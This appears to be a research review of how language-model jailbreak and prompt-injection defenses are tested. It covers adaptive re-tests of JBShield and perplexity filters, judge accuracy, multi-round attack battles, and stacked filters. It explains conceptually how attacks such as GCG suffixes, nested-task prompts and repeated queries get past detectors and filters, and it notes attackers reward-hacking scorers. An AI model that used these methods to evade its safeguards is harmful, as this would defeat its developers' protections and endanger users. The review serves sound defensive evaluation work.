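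Some jailbreak defenses were tested with attacks that did not target the full defense, and these tests closely resemble the image-classifier tests of 2018. The attack on retokenization ran its optimizer with the random splitting switched off, and SmoothLLM's developers attacked an imitation that added less noise than the real system. They also argued that GCG could not attack SmoothLLM directly because a vote has no useful derivative, much as PixelDefend's developers had dismissed an attack on their whole system.

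### JBShield and its 0%

JBShield is a recent example of a defense whose adaptive test outsiders could not check. It reads the model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt, and flags the prompt if it finds signs of both harmful content and a jailbreak. A second component adjusts the activations to make the model refuse. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), the developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B even when they modified GCG's loss to work against the detector.

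Derya and Sunar found that the JBShield paper did not describe this modified loss in detail and that no code for the test was public. They could not repeat the test, so they designed their own. Their attacker knew everything about the model and the defense and could run up to 600 GCG steps on each of 100 harmful requests.

The first version of their attack, which weakened the model's refusals but ignored the detector, reached an attack success rate (ASR) of between 1% and 6%. The second version targeted the detector, and its ASR was 0%, 6%, 13%, 14%, 40% and 50% across six choices of its two adjustable weights. The final version combined the aims of the first two, averaging 46.2% over five settings and reaching 53.4% in the best one. With JBShield's second component included, the ASR was at most 30.7%.

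In the second version, four of the six choices of weights gave an attack success rate of 14% or less. A developer who tried only those could have concluded in good faith that JBShield resists adaptive attacks. Readers can judge such a conclusion only if the paper gives the loss, the weights and the other settings that the developers tried.

The published rates are slightly higher than the share of requests the attacker can get answered, because Derya and Sunar count only requests for which the optimizer produced a candidate suffix. In the final attack's best setting, the optimizer produced suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests, so the 53.4% rate means about 47 requests were answered. The second version's best result, 50% of 94 suffixes, is also 47 requests. The final attack was therefore no better than the second version at its best, though it depended less on a lucky choice of weights.

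Either way, the re-test disproves the 0% attack success rate. About half the requests still failed even though the attacker had complete access, so the re-test doesn't show that JBShield is useless. It covers only one eight-billion-parameter model and one family of attacks.

Derya and Sunar also benefit from JBShield's failure, because their paper proposes a competing defense based on what their attack showed. They attacked this defense too, with full knowledge of it, and report an ASR of at most 7% at 13 times the computation. That figure has the same standing as JBShield's 0% before the re-test, because only the defense's own developers have attacked it. They print the loss functions of their attacks on JBShield, so others can rebuild them, but say they will release their code only after peer review.

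### The charge that testing has become worse

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot the lessons of image classification when they moved on to language models. They criticize researchers for reusing fixed prompt collections and for running generic optimizers on modest budgets without adapting them to the defense. They write that in this second respect, evaluation is "strictly worse" than it was in adversarial machine learning a decade ago.

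Nicholas Carlini co-wrote all three image studies and the 2025 reassessment, and Florian Tramèr co-wrote the 2020 study and the reassessment. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion, but Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote it, so it is not independent confirmation.

The charge that language-model defense papers repeated the errors of image-classifier research from a decade before 2025 is hard to sustain if taken literally. Even in 2017, almost no image defense had an adaptive test, whereas nine of the fourteen language-model defenses in the table had one, although those tests were weak or mismatched.

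Some developers clearly tried to adapt their attacks. Jain and colleagues cite all three image studies and designed a separate adaptive attack for each of the three kinds of defense they wrapped around a model. SmoothLLM lists resistance to adaptive attacks among its requirements and includes an attack built to test it. Data Sentinel's developers fine-tuned its detector against simulated attackers and, as Nasr and colleagues themselves report, tested it with handwritten adaptive attacks and with GCG.

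These three cases look most like the image papers of 2020, whose developers also tried adaptive attacks, but inadequate ones. It is fairer to say that language-model researchers repeated the earlier stages of image-classifier research, even though they had the written lessons that image researchers lacked in 2017.

The charge of repeating earlier errors is stronger when it concerns testing only with unadapted attacks, because these reveal less about language-model defenses than they did about image-classifier defenses. The generic image attack exposed weaknesses in six of the ten detectors studied in 2017 without any adaptation. Generic GCG produces gibberish, so a perplexity filter can stop it completely even if a better attack beats that filter almost every time.

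### Whether a good test was possible in 2023

The early papers can be defended because text optimizers were weak, as Jain and colleagues reported. A researcher who adapted GCG to a perplexity filter in good faith in 2023 would have seen the attack fail. Nobody could know how long the optimizers would stay weak, and Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness might soon disappear or might not.

Other evidence supports this account. LLM Self Defense intended to include GCG in its test but could not get it to produce working suffixes. Nasr and colleagues blame the two habits they criticize partly on the lack of effective automated attacks and the high cost of those that exist. Their search attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its prompts, and no comparable model was available in 2023.

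But the explanation does not cover the whole-prompt perplexity filter. Chen and colleagues later beat this filter by scoring candidates on the complete system, using about a tenth of the compute that Jain and colleagues had allowed.

The general advice behind this attack had already been published in 2020, when *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* told researchers to attack the whole defense, avoid unnecessary extra loss terms, and try attacks that need only scores when gradients work poorly. Jain and colleagues instead added a perplexity term, so the fault was at least partly in the loss, not only in the optimizer.

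This judgment is made with hindsight. The later attack relied on warm starts, a technique from a 2024 paper. Still, it reached 36% without them, which would have been enough to show in 2023 that the filter was not secure. Chen and colleagues also attacked a newer model, and they did not attack the windowed filter, which had given Jain and colleagues their best results.

The excuse is weaker still for RPO, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024. Nasr and colleagues broke RPO with attacks that included the original 2023 version of GCG, which was available to RPO's developers.

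Developers did not need an optimizer in 2023 to find some of these weaknesses. People were already writing jailbreaks by hand, and Alon and Kamfonas found that their perplexity classifier missed all 23 handwritten ones in its test set. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defense to spend some time trying to break it manually, because its developers are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

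Jain and colleagues also wanted to limit the attacker's computing budget, but Athalye and colleagues had rejected such limits for images in 2018. If an attack on one defense takes one second and an attack on another takes ten, they wrote, the second defense is no more robust. This argument is convincing when the attacks need trivial amounts of computing, as in their example, but less so when each prompt takes hours of computing and the attacker wants thousands of them. Testing a defense under a limited budget is therefore reasonable as long as its developers claim robustness only against attackers with that budget.

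### Chosen defenses and counted ones

The later results in the table do not show what share of all language-model defenses would fail an adaptive test, because the defenses are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues picked theirs to cover a range of techniques, and Derya and Sunar chose JBShield because its developers had reported an ASR of 0% against a modified GCG. Re-testers also have little reason to spend weeks on a defense they expect to hold, and a failed attack is harder to publish than a successful one. These choices and incentives probably make the failure rate higher among re-tested defenses than among all defenses.

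The image studies of 2017 and 2018 had a better way of selecting defenses. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on detection, whatever their quality, and Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their criteria. Neither rule depended on which defenses looked easy to break, so Athalye and colleagues could report that seven of nine defenses in a defined group relied on obfuscated gradients. The 2020 study chose its thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, but it fixed the list beforehand and published all the results.

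Nasr and colleagues write that "most" language-model defenses are no longer tested against strong adaptive attacks. They support this with examples rather than a count of defense papers, citing eight works that reused fixed prompts and three that ran generic optimizers. To measure the share, researchers could record whether each language-model defense paper from one conference has an adaptive test, what the attacker optimized, and whether the code is public. Repeating this for several years would show whether testing is improving, as it did for image classifiers between 2017 and 2020.

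## Why language-model defenses are harder to evaluate than image classifiers

Image researchers improved their tests within about three years, partly because they had a well-defined problem. A typical test let the attacker change each pixel's brightness by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Every picture had a correct label, so a program could count the successful attacks. The attacks also took little computation. Jain and colleagues note that one to five gradient computations are enough to fool an image classifier. Developers still made mistakes in these tests, but they largely agreed on what they were measuring.

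Tests of language-model defenses have no natural limit on the input, no correct label for an answer, and no optimizer that reliably finds the worst case with little compute. Rando and colleagues argue that security problems have therefore become harder to define, solve and evaluate.

### No limit, no label, no reliable optimizer

Real attackers can alter a picture however they like, so the limit on pixel changes set only a minimum requirement. A robust classifier must withstand tiny changes, but one that does may still fail under larger ones. Still, everyone could test against the same limit and compare results. Jain and colleagues see little point in such a limit for text, because nobody inspects the prompts and an attack does not have to look innocent. The only bound is the model's context length, which is too large to matter.

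Without a limit on how much an attacker can change the input, it is unclear what counts as an attack. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it. The model produces harmful text, but the user has learned nothing and found no new weakness.

A language model's answer has no correct label because harm depends on the developer's policy and on the reader. People also have trouble judging harm when they lack the expertise to tell, for example, whether instructions for a bomb would work. Utility is just as hard to measure because people use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks.

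The main difficulty may be the lack of a good optimizer for attacking language models. For image classifiers, according to Nasr and colleagues, the best attack was usually a program that a person wrote and then ran. Attacking language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks by hand for each target. A developer therefore can't run one standard program and trust the result.

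Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image misclassification, because a model only has to avoid a behavior in every context, while a classifier has to give each label in the right context. This argument is convincing when the behavior is easy to specify, as in the Purple Problem, where the model must never output the word "purple". Perplexity filtering and paraphrasing both failed on this problem. Rando and colleagues recommend studying formal problems like it, because researchers who can't solve them have little hope of solving vaguer ones.

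### How the judge changes the result

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automatic judges with human labels on two collections of answers. JailbreakQR has 400 answers from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, which are harder to judge because none is an outright refusal. People labeled only 73 of the 330 as successful jailbreaks.

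Five of the judges are procedures that a language model carries out, and Mu used the same model for all five. The sixth, HarmBench's judge, is a classifier with its own parameters. The table gives F1 scores for three of the judges. F1 combines the share of counted successes that are real with the share of real successes that the judge counts.

| Judge | How it decides | F1, JailbreakQR | F1, JailMeter-Eva |
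|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | Splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each | 92.5% | 89.3% |
| StrongReject | Checks for a refusal, then rates how specific and convincing the answer is | 89.8% | 85.0% |
| JailbreakBench | Asks for a single overall verdict | 81.2% | 69.6% |

HarmBench's judge scored 88.5% on JailbreakQR, agreeing with the human labels on 353 of the 400 answers. StrongReject agreed on 358, so the order of these two means little. JADES agreed on 369.

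The JailbreakBench judge was right about 85.5% of the JailMeter-Eva answers. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 successes, of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, so the judge's ASR was 26% instead of 22%. If a defense reduced every answer to harmless text of the kind in this collection, there would be no successes to miss, so the errors would not cancel and the judge would still give an ASR of about 12%. Plain refusals are easier to recognize, so the judge would overstate the ASR less for a defense that mostly refuses.

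The ranking warrants some caution. JADES and JailbreakQR have the same developers, as do JailMeter-Eva and another of the six judges. But JADES also came first on JailMeter-Eva, which its developers did not make, and this makes the result more credible. All the answers are in English, and the human annotators sometimes disagreed.

### Scores without a real break

An attacker who optimizes against a scorer may learn to get high scores without achieving the goal, which is called reward hacking. Nasr and colleagues warn that safety classifiers are vulnerable to both reward hacking and adversarial examples.

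Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), a different team from Jain and colleagues (2023), provide concrete cases in *Adaptive Adversaries*. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, about half of them prompt injections, in which a model does a job such as reviewing code. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play both attacker and defender. The models have no added defenses, so the results are useful here as evidence about testing.

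In one scenario, the attacker has to get a reviewer to approve vulnerable code. The automatic check uses only the reviewer's verdict, so it counted two attacks as successes even though the attacker had submitted repaired code and the reviewer was right to approve it.

Repetition caused a similar problem. The main scoring rule mostly checks specific fields of the output and counts 108 successes in 945 battles (individual contests). A broader rule searches the whole output for forbidden text and counts 152. In some of the additional successes, the model repeated text that the attacker had supplied, which violates the ban on printing the text but reveals nothing the attacker did not already know. The main rule, however, can miss real leaks because of its filter for refusals.

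The choice of rule changes which model looks safest. Opus has a lower ASR than GPT-5.4 under the main rule (7.9% versus 9.5%) but a higher one under the broader rule (15.2% versus 10.8%). Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but reporting only one set of figures would hide that the order depends on the rule.

A judge can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Rando and colleagues note that a strong attack may fool the judge as well as the model, so that the judge labels a harmful answer harmless. If a defense uses the same judge as its output filter, the test will find no successful attacks, because the filter has already removed every answer the judge would count as harmful.

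### Rounds and memory

Each battle in *Adaptive Adversaries* lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker reads the defender's reply and tries again, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the last. The table shows the ASR against each defender if the battles had stopped earlier:

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
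| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain, Hartmann and Li report an attack success rate (ASR) of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds in their conference abstract. In both versions, a test that scored only the first message would have found almost nothing. The ASR was still rising when the researchers ended the battles at 15 rounds to save computing, and an attacker has no reason to stop there.

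Extra attempts helped mainly because the attacker learned from them. In a control experiment on three scenarios, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

With an Opus attacker, the attack success rate was 57% against a defender with no memory of earlier rounds and 31% against one that retained them. A service whose users can open a new conversation at any time is closer to the no-memory case.

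The results also depend on which model attacks. Against Opus, the Opus attacker won 14% of its battles and the GPT-5.4 attacker won 3%. The attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low attack success rate may partly reflect the attacker's safety training.

Jain, Hartmann and Li replayed 62 successful attacks word for word. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12%. This is direct evidence against testing with a fixed set of prompts, since most of those prompts were written for some other model.

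### Equal query budgets

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, looked at budgets for jailbreaks. They count a request as jailbroken if any attempt within a fixed number of queries succeeds:

ASR = (number of requests with at least one success in q queries) / (number of requests)

To see how much the budget alone matters, they sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests, with no attack, again and again:

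| Tries per request | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 4% | 7% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 7% | 7% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 9% | 8% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% | 11% |

On average, a single try succeeded about 33% of the time on Vicuna and 32% on GPT-3.5, so the models would have looked about equally safe in a test with one try per request. After 80 tries per request, however, Vicuna had answered 98 requests and GPT-3.5 only 67, because GPT-3.5 answers some requests often and others never.

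An attack can also do worse than repeating the plain request. On Vicuna, sending the plain request 80 times had a higher ASR than TAP with 80 queries (75%) or ReNeLLM (91%), an attack in which a language model rewrites the request and nests it in another task. On GPT-4o, however, ReNeLLM reached 87%, so disguising the request does help against a model that refuses consistently.

### Defenses in combination

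Luo and Han used the same budgets, from 5 to 80 queries per request, to test 15 defenses alone and in combination. From 19 attacks, they picked five that worked well on undefended models. They scored each defense by how much it reduced the ASR, averaged over the five attacks and over Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Used alone, self-reminders reduced it by 18%, in-context defense by 12% and RPO by 2%. Trained classifiers did far better, and the researchers recommend three combinations of them:

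| Combination | Average reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input filters, a self-reminder and three output filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Two input filters and two output filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Two small input filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

On two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the reductions ranged from 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations wrongly refused 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

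The layers handle SequentialBreak, which places the harmful request in a series of other tasks, worse than the averages suggest. On Vicuna, the second combination's input filters alone cut SequentialBreak's ASR from 100% to 19%, and its output filters alone cut it to 56%. The ASR was 20% with both, so the output filters added nothing. ReNeLLM's ASR was 48% with the input filters, 11% with the output filters and 4% with both, which is about what independent failures would give. Differences of a few points are not reliable, though, since another attack's ASR rose from 0% to 3% when the output filters were added to the input filters, and an extra filter can't help an attack.

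The larger problem is that the test is static. The attackers had generous budgets, but Luo and Han chose the attacks on undefended models and did not adapt them to the filters. They explain that picking attacks for each defense could look like cherry-picking. Their rule is reasonable for comparing defenses, but real attackers pick the attack that works best on the system they face. The 97.4% is therefore the most protection one could hope for from this combination.

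Luo and Han also left out the most advanced commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. They add that providers may apply stricter filters to flagged accounts, so two researchers may get different results from what looks like the same model.

### Whether a secret defense needs to survive a white-box attack

Jain and colleagues settled for gray-box tests because commercial models are secret. Nasr and colleagues assume the attacker knows the defense's design, a principle they trace to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They argue that otherwise a defense could appear strong only because the attacker didn't know how it worked.

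The two sides are partly talking about different secrets, the model's parameters and the defense's design. A company can keep the parameters secret for years, but the design often becomes known through papers, former employees or patient probing. Keeping the design secret may not help much anyway. MELON relies on a hidden test, yet on one model it failed in most scenarios against a search attack that had no information about the defense.

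Access to the running system seems to matter more to an attacker than knowing its secret details. The defenses that I²-GCG broke had resisted most suffixes until the attacker could optimize against the complete system. The search attack in the 2025 reassessment did not use the protected model's parameters, though it had access to the detectors' scores. A white-box failure alone is therefore weak evidence that a commercial service is vulnerable. But many of these defenses also fail against attackers who can only send prompts, so secret parameters are not a good reason to dismiss white-box failures.

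Rando and colleagues note that companies update closed models without announcing it, so outsiders can't tell which version they tested or reproduce earlier results.

### Whether a higher cost is security or only delay

Jain and colleagues value a defense that greatly increases the computation an attack needs, while Nasr and colleagues ask only whether a well-funded attacker could succeed. Nasr's group accepts that the computation needed for an attack can protect a system, as it does with encryption, which no one has enough computing power to break.

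A modest amount of work deters an attacker more if he has to repeat it often. In Anthropic's re-test of its first-generation classifiers, people who found a universal jailbreak needed about 27 hours on average. That is less than two minutes per question for someone who uses the jailbreak for 1,000 questions, but the full 27 hours for someone who uses it for one. The replay experiment suggests that successful attacks often keep working on the same model but rarely transfer to another, so a developer who changes the system often can make attackers repeat the work. The delay is useful if the developer notices the attacks and responds.

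Attacks are also taking less time and human effort as models take over the work. The battles in *Adaptive Adversaries* needed no human attacker and lasted less than seven minutes on average.

Rando and colleagues mention the view that layers of imperfect protection may be secure enough in practice. This is plausible when the attacker needs many correct answers in a row, or when the service bans attackers after a few failures. It is much less plausible for an agent that reads email, because a single successful injection can make it send a password to a stranger.
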